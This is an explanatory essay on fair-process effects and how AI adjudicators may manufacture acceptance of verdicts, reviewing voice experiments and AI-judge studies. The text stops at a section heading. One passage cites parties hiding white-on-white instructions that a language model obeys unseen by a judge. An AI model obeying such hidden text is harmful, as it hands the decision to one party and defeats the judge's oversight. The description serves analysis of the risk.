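# Fair-process effects and manufactured acceptance of AI verdicts

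## What fair-process effects and AI verdicts are

The fair-process effect is people's tendency to respond better to an outcome when they think the procedure behind it was fair. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s in settings such as courtrooms, police stops and workplaces. Much of that work concerns voice, the chance to present one's views or evidence to the decision-maker. The effect now matters to people who build AI systems that decide disputes, because a losing party who feels heard is less likely to object.

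In an invented case, a contractor claims $40,000 from a property owner for extra drainage work. The owner refuses to pay, and they agree to let an AI system decide. The contractor uploads the contract, her invoices and her emails. The system returns a summary of her claim (the owner asked for the work on site in March, she finished it in April, and he now denies ordering it), followed by a question about whether it has understood her. She corrects one date and clicks yes. Two days later she learns that she has lost because the contract requires a written order for any extra work and the system found none. She is disappointed, but she thinks she got a proper hearing and does not contest the award.

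Her acceptance is very weak evidence that the award was right. She is the best authority on what she was claiming, so her "yes" is good evidence that the summary was correct. But the award depended on whether a written order existed. If one of the owner's emails had contained such an order and the system had misread it, she would have seen the same summary and answered the same question. If she had also forgotten the email, she would have accepted the wrong award just as calmly.

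Acceptance is evidence that a verdict is right only to the extent that people accept right verdicts more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system decides 80% of cases correctly. If losing parties accept 90% of its correct verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones, then 80% of the accepted verdicts are correct, the same share as among all verdicts. If they accept only 45% of the wrong ones, the correct share among accepted verdicts rises to about 89%. A design feature that raised acceptance of wrong verdicts from 45% to 90% would therefore increase overall acceptance but make it useless as evidence that a verdict is right.

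### Voice, control and the fair-process effect

The research began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who analysed procedures by which party controls what. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the three decades of research that followed, MacCoun (2005) explains their two terms. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments the decider hears, and decision control is influence over the decision. People who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation they give some process control to a third party but keep decision control. In an idealised adversarial trial they keep process control but give up decision control, and in an idealised inquisitorial procedure the third party has both. The contractor's position was roughly that of a litigant in an adversarial trial, because she chose what to upload and corrected the summary but had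 no say in the award.

The line between the two kinds of control is easier to cross when an AI decides. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes parties who hide an instruction in white type on a white background, which a language model reads but a supervising judge does not. If the trick works, a party who was supposed to control only the evidence also controls the decision.

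Definitions of voice also vary in strictness. According to the 2023 article *Feeling heard*, people experience voice when they feel able to make their views known and have those in charge consider them, even if they don't influence the decision. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, from the same year, requires deciders to take the views seriously and work them into the decision. By that stricter definition, the contractor had voice only if the system used her corrected summary in its reasoning, which she could not observe. The looser definition is more useful for studying acceptance because it separates the experience of being heard from any effect on the result, and experimenters have found that the experience alone can make a procedure seem fairer.

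In the 1980s, New Jersey officials underestimated how much people care about a hearing. They introduced mandatory, non-binding arbitration for car-accident suits worth up to $15,000, expecting it to reduce the courts' workload. As MacCoun recounts, the share of eligible cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because litigants who would otherwise have settled took the arbitration hearing instead. Their most common reason was to tell their side of the story, which both plaintiffs and defendants rated above winning or saving costs.

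Hearings of this kind also let researchers measure acceptance by what litigants do as well as what they say, because a litigant who dislikes a non-binding award can reject it and demand a trial. In pooled data from federal courts in nine states, the decision to accept an award was more strongly correlated with the litigant's judgement of the procedure (a standardised path coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). MacCoun warns against reading such comparisons as a general ranking of process over outcome. A more stable pattern, across 45 studies, is that procedure matters most to people who are unhappy with their outcome, and these are the people whose acceptance a dispute system most needs.

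*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a 2021 study of defendants in Dutch criminal cases, explains how the fair-process effect can weaken or even reverse. Someone who loses under a procedure she thinks is fair can blame only herself, whereas an unfair procedure gives her an excuse that protects her self-esteem.

### AI adjudication and accuracy

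AI adjudication is the use of an AI system to decide a dispute, or to draft the decision that a human then signs. The contractor's case belongs to the first kind, but its summary step comes from a real service of the second kind, the AI Arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations, launched it in November 2025 for construction disputes argued on documents alone. In the association's podcast episode *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, recorded the week after the launch, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, explained that the software restates each party's claims, evidence and legal arguments and asks, "Did I get it right?" She tied this step to the research on procedural fairness, saying that parties who feel heard and understood will "accept outcomes that are negative to their position".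 The invented case leaves out the human arbitrator, who, according to the association's current service page, *AI Arbitrator*, reviews the software's analysis, decides every case and issues the award.

Accuracy means how often verdicts match the answer that is correct by a standard independent of the procedure. The contractor's dispute has such a standard, at least in part, because the emails either contain a written order or do not. A system's rate of agreement with human arbitrators is not the same as its accuracy, since a system that learned from past awards could match arbitrators closely and repeat their mistakes. Public impressions of accuracy also differ from accuracy itself. In a survey that MacCoun ran with the psychologist Tom Tyler, citizens rated the traditional twelve-person jury as both fairer and more accurate than a judge sitting alone, but the survey did not check any verdicts.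 Some disputes have no independently checkable answer, and philosophers disagree about whether a fair procedure is enough in these cases (pure proceduralism) or must also tend towards correct results (epistemic proceduralism).

### AI debate

An AI debate is a protocol in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In their version, two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the more truthful and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent gains by exposing it. This kind of debate resembles a court hearing because the two sides choose what the judge hears and the judge alone decides.

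AI debate's resemblance to an adversarial trial could make it seem fair. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to compare ways of resolving a conflict, described without words such as "lawyer" and "judge", and a strong majority still picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Yet MacCoun reports that, in the same research programme, the adversarial format gave a more biased selection of the available facts than a format in which a neutral third party gathered the evidence. So a procedure can seem fairer while giving the decider worse information. Those experiments used human advocates, and AI debaters may behave differently. The analogy is also incomplete because the debaters hold the process control. A contractor whose claim they argue over shares that control only if one of them uses her material and speaks on her behalf, as a lawyer would.

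### Perceived and normative legitimacy

A decider has perceived legitimacy when the people affected believe it has the right to decide, and normative legitimacy when it actually has that right, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the idea of perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants hold certain beliefs about it. Philosophers have offered several tests of normative legitimacy, most of them with states in mind. Joseph Raz, who treats political authority as one case of authority in general, holds that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

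By Raz's test, the AI system has legitimate authority over the contractor if it reads construction contracts more reliably than she does, and only evidence about its reading of contracts could establish that. John Locke's criterion is instead consent. Both parties agreed to let the system decide, so it may have had the right to decide even if it decided wrongly. Normative legitimacy therefore does not guarantee a correct verdict, and on some accounts it does not depend on accuracy at all.

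A decision-maker can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. ARY News' *Conman 'judge' arrested in India for running fake court* (2024) reports that in October 2024 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested Morris Samuel Christian, whom they accused of posing as a judge for nearly five years. He allegedly promised swift rulings on land disputes for a large fee and heard cases in an office furnished like a real court. According to Bar and Bench, a legal news site, he reportedly appointed himself arbitrator and issued awards in favour of one side. If the allegations are true, he had no right to decide anything, yet NDTV reported that he fooled many people into believing they were in a legitimate court.

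A legitimate decision can also seem illegitimate. Suppose two firms validly appoint an arbitrator and agree to a decision based on documents, without written reasons. The arbitrator reads the whole file, applies the contract correctly and sends the losing firm one line dismissing its claim. The firm's owner wrongly concludes that nobody opened her papers and that the arbitrator had no right to decide. Engel argues that such mismatches arise in government because the public may not know about good governance and may not notice bad governance, so perceived legitimacy does not track performance one to one.

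### The question about designing for acceptance

Manufactured acceptance occurs when the builder of an AI adjudicator chooses a feature because it raises acceptance of the verdicts, without evidence that they deserve to be accepted. The questions are what such acceptance is worth and whether producing it wrongs the parties.

Fair procedures are worth having. Asking a party to confirm a summary may catch a misunderstanding before it spoils the award, and a losing party is owed a respectful hearing in any case. The worry arises when a system's builders have never measured its accuracy and point to contented losers instead, even if the system outperforms every human arbitrator. If they had measured its accuracy and published good results, the same summary screen would not raise this worry.

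People designed procedures to win acceptance long before AI. MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse them unless a court had heard her. So the judge put on his robe and had her take the witness chair in an otherwise empty courtroom. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement. Nothing in the anecdote suggests that the terms were bad for her, but the hearing would have worked just as well if they had been. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal. His goal was for fewer clients to contest their claims, which is different from making the adjusters' decisions more correct.

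The robe and the empty courtroom took up a judge's time for one plaintiff, whereas software can restate the claim of every party who files. McCormack presents this as an advantage over the courts, and she has a point, because judges with heavy caseloads can never give such feedback, as she notes in the American Arbitration Association podcast. A builder whose system gives poor verdicts can restate claims just as easily.

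A process designed so that losers accept the result without resentment gives them something they value, because people want to be heard for reasons of dignity as well as advantage. Disputes also have to end somehow, and acceptance spares both sides further conflict. However, whoever controls the procedure can exploit people's wish to be heard. A loser who feels heard is also less likely to challenge the verdict, and without her challenge a wrong verdict may never come to light.

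## Why having a say raises acceptance even when it changes nothing

Litigants who feel heard may accept a result for that reason, but they may also have had stronger cases or calmer temperaments. Surveys cannot fully separate these causes, but experiments can, because researchers choose at random who gets to speak, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

### What the experiments found

The psychologist Robert Folger took the term "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman, and his 1977 experiment produced the first result under that name. He studied voice together with whether people's outcomes improved over time, and found that the effect of speaking depended on what people later received.

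In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it comes too late to change the decision. They gave 179 students a task with a work goal. Some students could state their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who had no say. The higher ratings from those who spoke beforehand suggest that people want to influence the decision, while the ratings from those who spoke afterwards suggest that people also value having a say apart from any effect on the outcome, which researchers call non-instrumental voice.

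The evidence from people who speak after a decision is weaker than it seems. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier findings that these people often think their words may still affect what they get. For example, a student who complains about a goal may hope that the experimenter will relent.

The opportunity to speak may matter even when people don't use it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not.

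Participants lose no money by giving a fairness rating, so Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, measured reactions in money. They put participants in groups of three at a laboratory in Cologne. Two members of each group counted zeros on a screen. One solved twelve screens worth 150 units each and the other solved four worth 50 each, so together they earned 2,000 units. The two could disagree about a fair division because the busier worker deserved 1,800 units if shares followed output, 1,500 if they followed the number of screens, and 1,000 if they were equal. The third participant, who received a flat €5 regardless of the split, then divided the money "in a fair way".

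In the comparison groups, nobody could address the decider. In a second set, the busier worker sent the decider the division she thought fair, and in a third, she could add a message of up to 800 characters. The busier worker then received another 1,000 units, worth €5, and could give any part of it to the decider. She did not yet know the decision, so she had to name a gift for each of the 21 possible divisions, including those in which the decider had plainly ignored her.

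Workers without voice gave 103 units on average. Those who had sent only a number gave 210, and those who had also written a message gave 181. Gifts were about 90% higher with voice on average, although the increase was less than 50 cents in cash. Average gifts were higher with voice at every possible division of the money, and the difference was statistically reliable except towards the extremes, for instance when the worker got less than a quarter. Adding a message had no detectable advantage over sending only a number.

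Having voice did not get these workers a better deal. The earnings reported by Kleine and colleagues imply that deciders awarded them about 1,170 units on average, compared with nearly 1,290 for workers without voice. Yet in the closing questionnaire, the two groups with voice rated the outcome as fairer (6.8 and 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 5.3) and were somewhat more willing to accept the decision (7.5 and 7.4, against 6.4). The difference in acceptance was statistically significant only for workers who had sent just a number.

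The other worker in each group never had a say. Even so, the busier workers who could write a message rated the procedure as fairer, both to themselves and in general, than did workers in the groups where nobody had a say. A party's feeling that she got a proper hearing is therefore poor evidence that her opponent was heard.

The whole increase in gifts came from women, who gave 107 units without voice and 282 or 232 with it, while men gave between 100 and 107 in every condition. Kleine and colleagues had not predicted this difference and do not explain it. MacCoun reports that male and female litigants in injury cases weighed the features of a procedure in much the same way, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

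The other result comes from a follow-up in which the worker's gift went to a charity instead of the decider. These gifts averaged 184 units without voice and 197 with it, a negligible difference. Voice should have increased them too if it simply put people in a generous mood, so Kleine and colleagues infer that it changes people's view of the decider in particular. But voice also did not reliably raise fairness ratings in the follow-up. It may have had little effect on those participants, in which case their gifts are weak evidence of how voice works.

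### Three explanations

Thibaut and Walker thought that people value voice because it helps them get what they want. A party who can influence the evidence improves her chances, so she regards the procedure as fair. On this expectation account, people with voice should expect better outcomes and therefore rate the procedure as fairer. Voice that obviously cannot affect the decision should barely raise fairness ratings.

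Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, based on people's standing in a group. People depend on groups and on those who run them, which makes them vulnerable to neglect or exclusion, so they look for signs of where they stand. An authority that asks for someone's views signals that she counts. On this account, voice can raise acceptance without changing the decision, as long as the decider seems to take the speaker seriously. It should also matter more when the speaker cares about her relationship with the authority.

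Several of the studies that MacCoun reviews support that last prediction. Procedural fairness has stronger effects when people identify strongly with the group and, in most studies, when the authority belongs to their own group. In a survey of union members from several ethnic groups, those who thought a procedure fair were generally more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions, except those who identified strongly with their minority group and weakly with American society. If the standing account is right, whether having a say makes people more willing to accept an AI's decision may depend largely on whether they can take software's attention as a sign of respect. Experiments with AI deciders have begun to test this.

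Kees van den Bos and Lind developed a third explanation, called fairness heuristic theory. People often have to let others decide for them without knowing whether those others are trustworthy. They also rarely know enough to judge the outcome, for instance because they cannot see what other people received. So they use the fairness of the procedure as a shortcut, and if they get a fair hearing, they infer that the decider is probably trustworthy.

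If the shortcut account is right, voice should matter less as people learn more, and van den Bos and his colleagues found this in a series of experiments. Voice had weaker effects when participants already knew whether the decider was trustworthy, knew what others had received, or learned the outcome before the procedure. MacCoun notes that the effect rarely disappeared, and that nobody knows how often such conditions occur outside the laboratory. He also thinks the shortcut and standing accounts share a motive, since in both of them people use procedures to find out whether they are safe when someone else has power over them.

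The shortcut account has the awkward implication that a hearing before an AI adjudicator should influence parties most when nobody has published evidence of the system's accuracy. A party who knew how often the system reached the wrong result would have less need to judge it by how it treated her, but most parties don't know this.

### Voice and the expectation of winning

Hildreth and colleagues tested the expectation account directly by asking people about their prospects before telling them the result. In the first of two studies, 129 undergraduates spent five minutes listing uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter told them the more creative half would win $5 each. Students in the voice condition filled in a form explaining why their ideas deserved to be judged more creative than other people's. The other students heard that participants normally get this opportunity but that they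 would not get it that day, and they wrote about their home towns instead.

Students with voice were more confident of winning, by roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale against 6.48 for students without voice. The students' confidence was almost unrelated to their fairness ratings (a correlation of 0.035), and Hildreth and colleagues found no sign that it explained why voice raised those ratings.

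The students' confidence was also partly an illusion, because half of them had to lose and giving everyone a say could not raise everyone's chances. Hildreth and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment in which people put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70% in a quiz about television comedies and at 6% in a quiz about the plants of the Amazon. The participants forgot that an easy topic is easy for the opponent too. A contractor who has just set out her case can make the same mistake, because the strengths of her argument are fresh in her mind and she has not seen the owner's argument.

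The form could not have helped any individual student either, because the researchers never graded the lists and assigned winning and losing at random. They later paid everyone the $5. This was sham voice, which is voice offered as if it could affect the decision when it cannot. The students did not know that, and it still made the procedure seem fairer to them.

The second study, with 355 participants, added a group that was told nothing about a chance to explain their ideas. This group rated the procedure's fairness at 6.28 on average, between the 6.58 from participants who had voice and the 6.09 from those whom the experimenter openly denied it. So part of the effect of voice may be resentment at losing a chance that others usually get. A company will get a more flattering result if it compares its hearing with an openly refused hearing than if it compares it with a procedure that never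 mentions one.

Hildreth and colleagues also asked these participants how valued and respected they felt. Feeling valued statistically explained the effect of voice when participants given a say were compared with those openly denied one, but not when they were compared with those told nothing about it. This partly supports the standing account, but the support is weaker than it first appears. Participants reported how valued they felt and how fair the procedure was at the same stage, and whether an experimenter cares about someone is close in meaning to whether he treats her fairly. The two measures correlated at 0.67.

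Kleine and colleagues, by contrast, found no increase in expectations. Workers who had a say felt they had much more influence on the decision than workers who didn't, but they expected slightly less money (about 1,230 units against 1,334), a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be because they told a neutral person what a fair division would be, whereas Hildreth's students argued that they were better than their rivals. Parties to a dispute usually argue for their own side, so having a say in adjudication seems more likely to raise expectations than to leave them unchanged.

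### When acceptance rests on a mistake

The value of acceptance depends partly on how voice produces it. Suppose the contractor accepts an award partly because she thinks her statement improved her chances. If it could not have done so, her acceptance rests partly on a mistake, and she might withdraw it if she found out. The experiments by Hildreth and colleagues offer some reassurance. Their participants formed a false belief about their chances, but their sense of fairness did not seem to depend on it.

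Other false beliefs could have the same effect. If the standing account is correct, people respond to voice because they take it to mean that the decider respects them and will consider what they say. A decider who invites a statement and then discards it unread gives the same impression. If the shortcut account is correct, a loser treats the hearing as a sign that the decider is competent and honest, although an unreliable decider can offer the same hearing. So even when having a say raises acceptance without raising anyone's hopes of winning, that acceptance may be ill-founded.

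A person who wants to speak for its own sake, knowing it will change nothing, makes none of these mistakes. The best evidence that such people exist comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so the choice has real consequences. Kleine and colleagues cite two relevant experiments. Xiao and Houser found in 2005 that people accepted low offers more often if they could send a message after receiving the offer. Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin found in 2012 that people would settle for less if they could first state their opinion to the experimenter, who had no part in setting the offer.

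The message could not change the offer in either experiment. But a message to a stingy proposer is also a way of punishing him, and it may have replaced a more expensive punishment, rejection. Something similar could happen in a dispute system that invites losing parties to comment on the award. Some would comment and feel that they had objected, when they might otherwise have lodged a challenge that somebody had to answer.

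People also judge procedures by different standards before and after a decision. MacCoun describes a 1999 study in which Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people preferred whichever procedure they thought would get them the best outcome, but later evaluated it by how it had treated them. Tyler and his colleagues think the later judgement is the better guide to what people value, because it draws on experience. MacCoun suspects that people may also be reconciling themselves to a result they cannot change. On either view, a party who chose an adjudicator for its accuracy and is now satisfied with how it treated her still doesn't know whether its verdict was accurate.

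### When voice backfires

Speaking and then losing can be worse than never having had the chance to speak, which researchers call the frustration effect. A person who has stated her case expects it to count, and a decision that disregards it can feel like an insult as well as a loss. Kleine and colleagues trace the idea to Folger's 1977 experiment. They hypothesized that workers who had spoken and received a bad division would give the decider less than silent workers would, but they found no division at which this happened.

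People have become frustrated more easily when the decider had something to gain. In the ultimatum experiments by Ong and his colleagues, people who addressed the experimenter settled for less, but people who addressed the proposer held out for more. The proposer keeps whatever he does not give away, so he looks greedy when he ignores a request. In experiments modelled on the workplace, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that participants rewarded bosses who followed their suggestions and retaliated against those who did not. Rankin's 2003 ultimatum experiment had a mixed result. Players who could make requests rejected more offers overall, but they were less likely than silent players to reject an offer of any given size.

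Whether having a say leads to acceptance or frustration seems to depend on whether the decider has an interest in the outcome. When a neutral person rejects an argument, the speaker can assume there were good reasons, but that is harder to assume of someone who profits from the rejection. By this reasoning, an insurer that uses its own AI system to rule on customers' claims is more likely to frustrate them than an independent arbitration body is. But this applies only if customers notice the conflict of interest, so a biased decision that looks neutral may not frustrate anyone.

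Hildreth and colleagues thought that voice would be of limited use as a pacifier because it raises people's hopes, and they warned that organisations which pretend to listen may be setting people up for disappointment. The losers in their own research showed no sign of this disappointment. After the researchers announced the results, participants who had had a say were more positive about the session and the experimenter than those who had not, and the difference was statistically reliable only among the losers. But these people had lost only a few dollars or a chance at a gift certificate, and they answered within minutes. Someone who has lost $40,000 may think about her hearing for longer and come to feel differently about it.

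Outside the laboratory, people can discover that a hearing was a sham. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel linked employees' perception of "pseudo voice" to less speaking up and more conflict among colleagues. Pseudo voice is an opportunity to speak that managers offer without intending to consider the answers. Hildreth's students were given an equally empty say, but they suspected nothing and reacted favourably.

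Discovery is probably more likely in a workplace than in a single dispute, because employees see which of their suggestions lead to changes and talk to each other about it. The contractor usually sees only their own award. If contractors who had lost before the same system met and found that it had misread all their emails, the summaries they had approved might start to seem insulting. MacCoun cites a 1979 experiment by Folger and colleagues which showed that other people's opinions of an allocation can change how fair it seems. A confidential dispute service prevents most such conversations between contractors.

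### How much the outcome matters

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), describes how procedure matters most to people who are unhappy with their outcome. It also describes how people care most about outcomes when they think the procedure was unfair, and react especially badly when both are poor. In one of the experiments reviewed, Jerald Greenberg paid people fairly or unfairly for clerical work and varied both how soundly he measured their performance and how considerately he treated them. He then gave them a chance to steal money, and they stole most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

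The same pattern appeared in studies of arbitration, hiring, layoffs, pay freezes and a smoking ban, mostly in the United States but also in Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. The exceptions were mainly in measures of how people felt about themselves. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an overall effect size because the studies measured such different reactions. They tabulated studies that had found the pattern on at least one main measure, so we cannot tell from their review how often researchers looked for it and failed to find it.

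Peter Esaiasson and colleagues studied acceptance of democratic governments' policy decisions in a large number of experiments, reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). They conclude that fair procedures have the effects earlier researchers described, but that whether people like the outcome is by far the strongest influence on whether they accept it. They think governments can gain little acceptance through procedure.

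The second study by Hildreth and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On an eight-point measure of reactions to the session, winning raised ratings by 0.66 of a point compared with losing. Having voice raised them by 0.25 of a point compared with hearing nothing about voice, and by 0.32 compared with being openly refused it.

Outcomes affect acceptance more than procedure does, but this is less discouraging for someone designing a dispute system than for a government. A government can sometimes choose a policy that most people like. An adjudicator has to disappoint somebody in nearly every case, and can make the loser happier with the outcome only by deciding differently. The procedure is the only part an adjudicator can improve for everyone, so even a modest effect of voice may be the largest available.

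A fair procedure may do little to raise acceptance among people who are sure they know the right answer. MacCoun describes experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues on verdicts in criminal cases. When the evidence was ambiguous, due process affected what participants thought of the verdict. When they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. The shortcut account would predict this, because someone who can check the answer doesn't need to infer it from the procedure. MacCoun still finds it puzzling, since litigants are presumably just as convinced of the right verdict in their own cases, yet the fairness of a trial influences them even when they lose. This may be because litigants can be convinced they are right without having evidence that settles the matter.

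### How large and how durable the effect is

Voice raised fairness ratings by about a third of a standard deviation in the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, and it raised willingness to accept the decision by about the same amount in the study by Kleine and colleagues. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with voice would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if voice had no effect. Voice increased gifts to the decider about twice as much, by 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, but this result came from fewer than 90 workers, and apparently only from the women among them.

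An effect of this size would not persuade a party determined to fight, but it could make a noticeable difference across thousands of cases, many of which involve someone unsure whether a challenge is worth the trouble. Designers can also produce it with very little effort, since a single number sent to the decider raised gifts as much as a written message did.

Laboratory studies provide almost no evidence about how long acceptance lasts. Kleine's sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and Hildreth's participants gave their last answers soon after hearing whether they had won. An award in a construction dispute may take weeks to enforce, and in that time the loser can reread her emails and talk to a lawyer.

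Field studies follow people for longer, but they usually measure fair treatment as a whole, with voice as one part of it. In one that MacCoun reviews, Lind and colleagues surveyed 996 people who had been laid off or fired and interviewed them again four months later. How these workers felt their employers had treated them at the end predicted who sued for wrongful dismissal better than the amount they could expect to win. Another study found that family doctors whom no patient had ever sued were more likely to ask for patients' opinions and encourage them to talk, but it found no such difference among surgeons.

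Perceived fairness sometimes predicts whether people say they accept a decision much better than it predicts what they then do. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with police and courts. Trust in the authorities' motives and a sense of fair treatment strongly predicted whether people accepted the decision (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32) but barely predicted whether they complied with it (0.12 and 0.06). Tyler and Huo suggest that people also comply because they fear punishment, which would dilute any effect of fairness. Losing parties in arbitration can face court enforcement, so their compliance may also be poor evidence of whether they accept the award.

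Most of the field evidence also leaves the direction of cause uncertain. People who already respect the police may both describe them as fair and obey the law, however the police treat them. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accept that perceived fair treatment is correlated with perceived legitimacy, and that perceived legitimacy is generally correlated with obeying the law. But they argue that nobody has established that an authority can change people's views or conduct by starting to treat them more fairly. Some of the studies reviewed by MacCoun reduce this doubt by measuring attitudes first and behaviour later, but an earlier cause could still explain both.

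The experiments provide good causal evidence for the immediate effect, so Nagin and Telep's objection does not apply to it. The objection does apply to the claim that a hearing keeps losers content for months or stops them from challenging the decision. The closest evidence for that claim comes from litigants who could reject a non-binding award, but researchers did not randomly assign which of them got the fairer hearing.

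## Design features that make AI decisions seem fairer

Nearly all the experiments on voice used human deciders, so the results may not apply to software. A losing party might see a hearing before a machine as an empty formality, and then the builder of an AI adjudicator would gain nothing by offering one. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this with two large online experiments in the United States.

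### The gap between human and AI judges

In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read a short story in which a decision goes against a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, refused bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller dies of a heart attack during his robbery. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Readers then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

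Participants rated algorithms 0.47 of a point lower than humans. In the second experiment, which used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58, or about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the standard errors that Chen and colleagues report. Participants preferred the human even though the bail story said both kinds of decider could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether the defendant would flee or reoffend.

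The type of case affected the ratings more than the type of decider did. Readers rated the human arbitrator who refused the refund 3.6 on average, and the algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence 4.4. This may be because the shop's terms forced John into arbitration, whereas people expect a court to sentence a robber. If so, parties' lack of real choice about arbitration may be a bigger problem for a company that sells AI arbitration than their dislike of AI.

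### A hearing and an intelligible decision

In the version with an AI hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm uses them to assess his credibility and emotions. Chen and colleagues saw reasons to think this hearing might or might not make a difference. Being heard may require a listener who can understand and empathise, which would make talking to an algorithm pointless. But Clifford Nass and other psychologists had found that people treat computers as social beings in many ways, so they might also respond to being heard by one.

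Across human and AI deciders combined, a hearing raised readers' fairness ratings by 0.30 points in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, about half the size of the gap. In standard deviations, this is roughly half the effect that Hildreth and colleagues found when people had a say themselves. Easy-to-follow reasoning raised ratings about as much as a hearing did.

Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human and one before an AI. But the estimated benefit was smaller for the AI in both experiments (0.13 points against 0.47 for the human in the first, and 0.23 against 0.36 in the second). Roughly pooling the two results gives a difference of 0.17 points, which falls just short of statistical significance. A hearing before an AI clearly has some value to people, but it may be worth somewhat less to them than a hearing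 before a human.

In the second experiment, readers thought an AI that held a hearing and gave reasoning they could understand was about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that AI judges could offer hearings in cases where human judges lack the resources to do so. But a human who does both is still seen as fairer than the AI, so the comparison unduly favors the AI unless the human alternative would do neither. That may be the case for a small claim that a court would otherwise decide on paper, but not for a construction dispute that would otherwise go to an arbitrator with time to hold a hearing.

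Readers in the "no hearing" groups learned that hearings sometimes take place but John did not get one. Like the open refusal in the second study by Hildreth and colleagues, this probably made the hearing look more valuable. But about a fifth of readers could not correctly recall whether John had had a hearing, which would make the measured effect too small. All of them were judging a stranger's treatment from a page of text, and someone who has pleaded with a machine and lost her own money might react quite differently.

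The evidence on intelligible reasoning is also limited because readers never saw any reasoning. One group learned that the decider used a flowchart, which anyone could follow to see how much each factor mattered and what would happen if the facts changed. The other group learned that the process was too complex to describe simply. Their ratings therefore measured the effect of an assurance that a company could give even about a system whose workings nobody fully understands. Chen and colleagues mention proposals to let a neural network decide and to explain its decisions with a simpler decision tree that approximates it. When the tree and the network disagree, a party who follows the tree's logic will understand a different process from the one used in her case.

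In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach had 4,250 participants judge public decisions such as the allocation of daycare places and university admissions. Giving reasons for the decision itself made it seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had decided. But a language model can write plausible reasons for a wrong decision, so a losing party learns little from being given reasons unless she can check them against her own file.

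### Why people rate AI judges lower

Chen and colleagues also asked readers how accurate the decider was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his case. They then estimated how much of the gap in fairness ratings each answer could explain. For example, if readers who think an AI and a human are equally accurate also rate them as equally fair, beliefs about accuracy explain the whole gap.

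In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, understanding of John's perspective for 12%, and voice for only 2%. Readers seem to have rated the AI lower mainly because they expected it to make more mistakes and overlook more facts. A hearing still raised the ratings of both kinds of decision-maker, so voice matters, but a lack of it does not seem to be the main reason people rate AI lower.

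The order of the questions weakens this result. Readers rated fairness first and accuracy later, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI judge may have lowered her accuracy rating to match the fairness rating she had just given. The analysis also assumes that nothing else influenced both answers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but they call the assumption strong and acknowledge that no data can verify it.

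If Chen and colleagues are right about the cause, the builder of an accurate system can close the gap by publishing evidence of its accuracy. They expect that the gap could shrink or even reverse in areas where people can check the answers. But the readers in their study had no such evidence and relied on impressions, which a builder can also improve through advertising or a more confident tone.

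### A human who signs off

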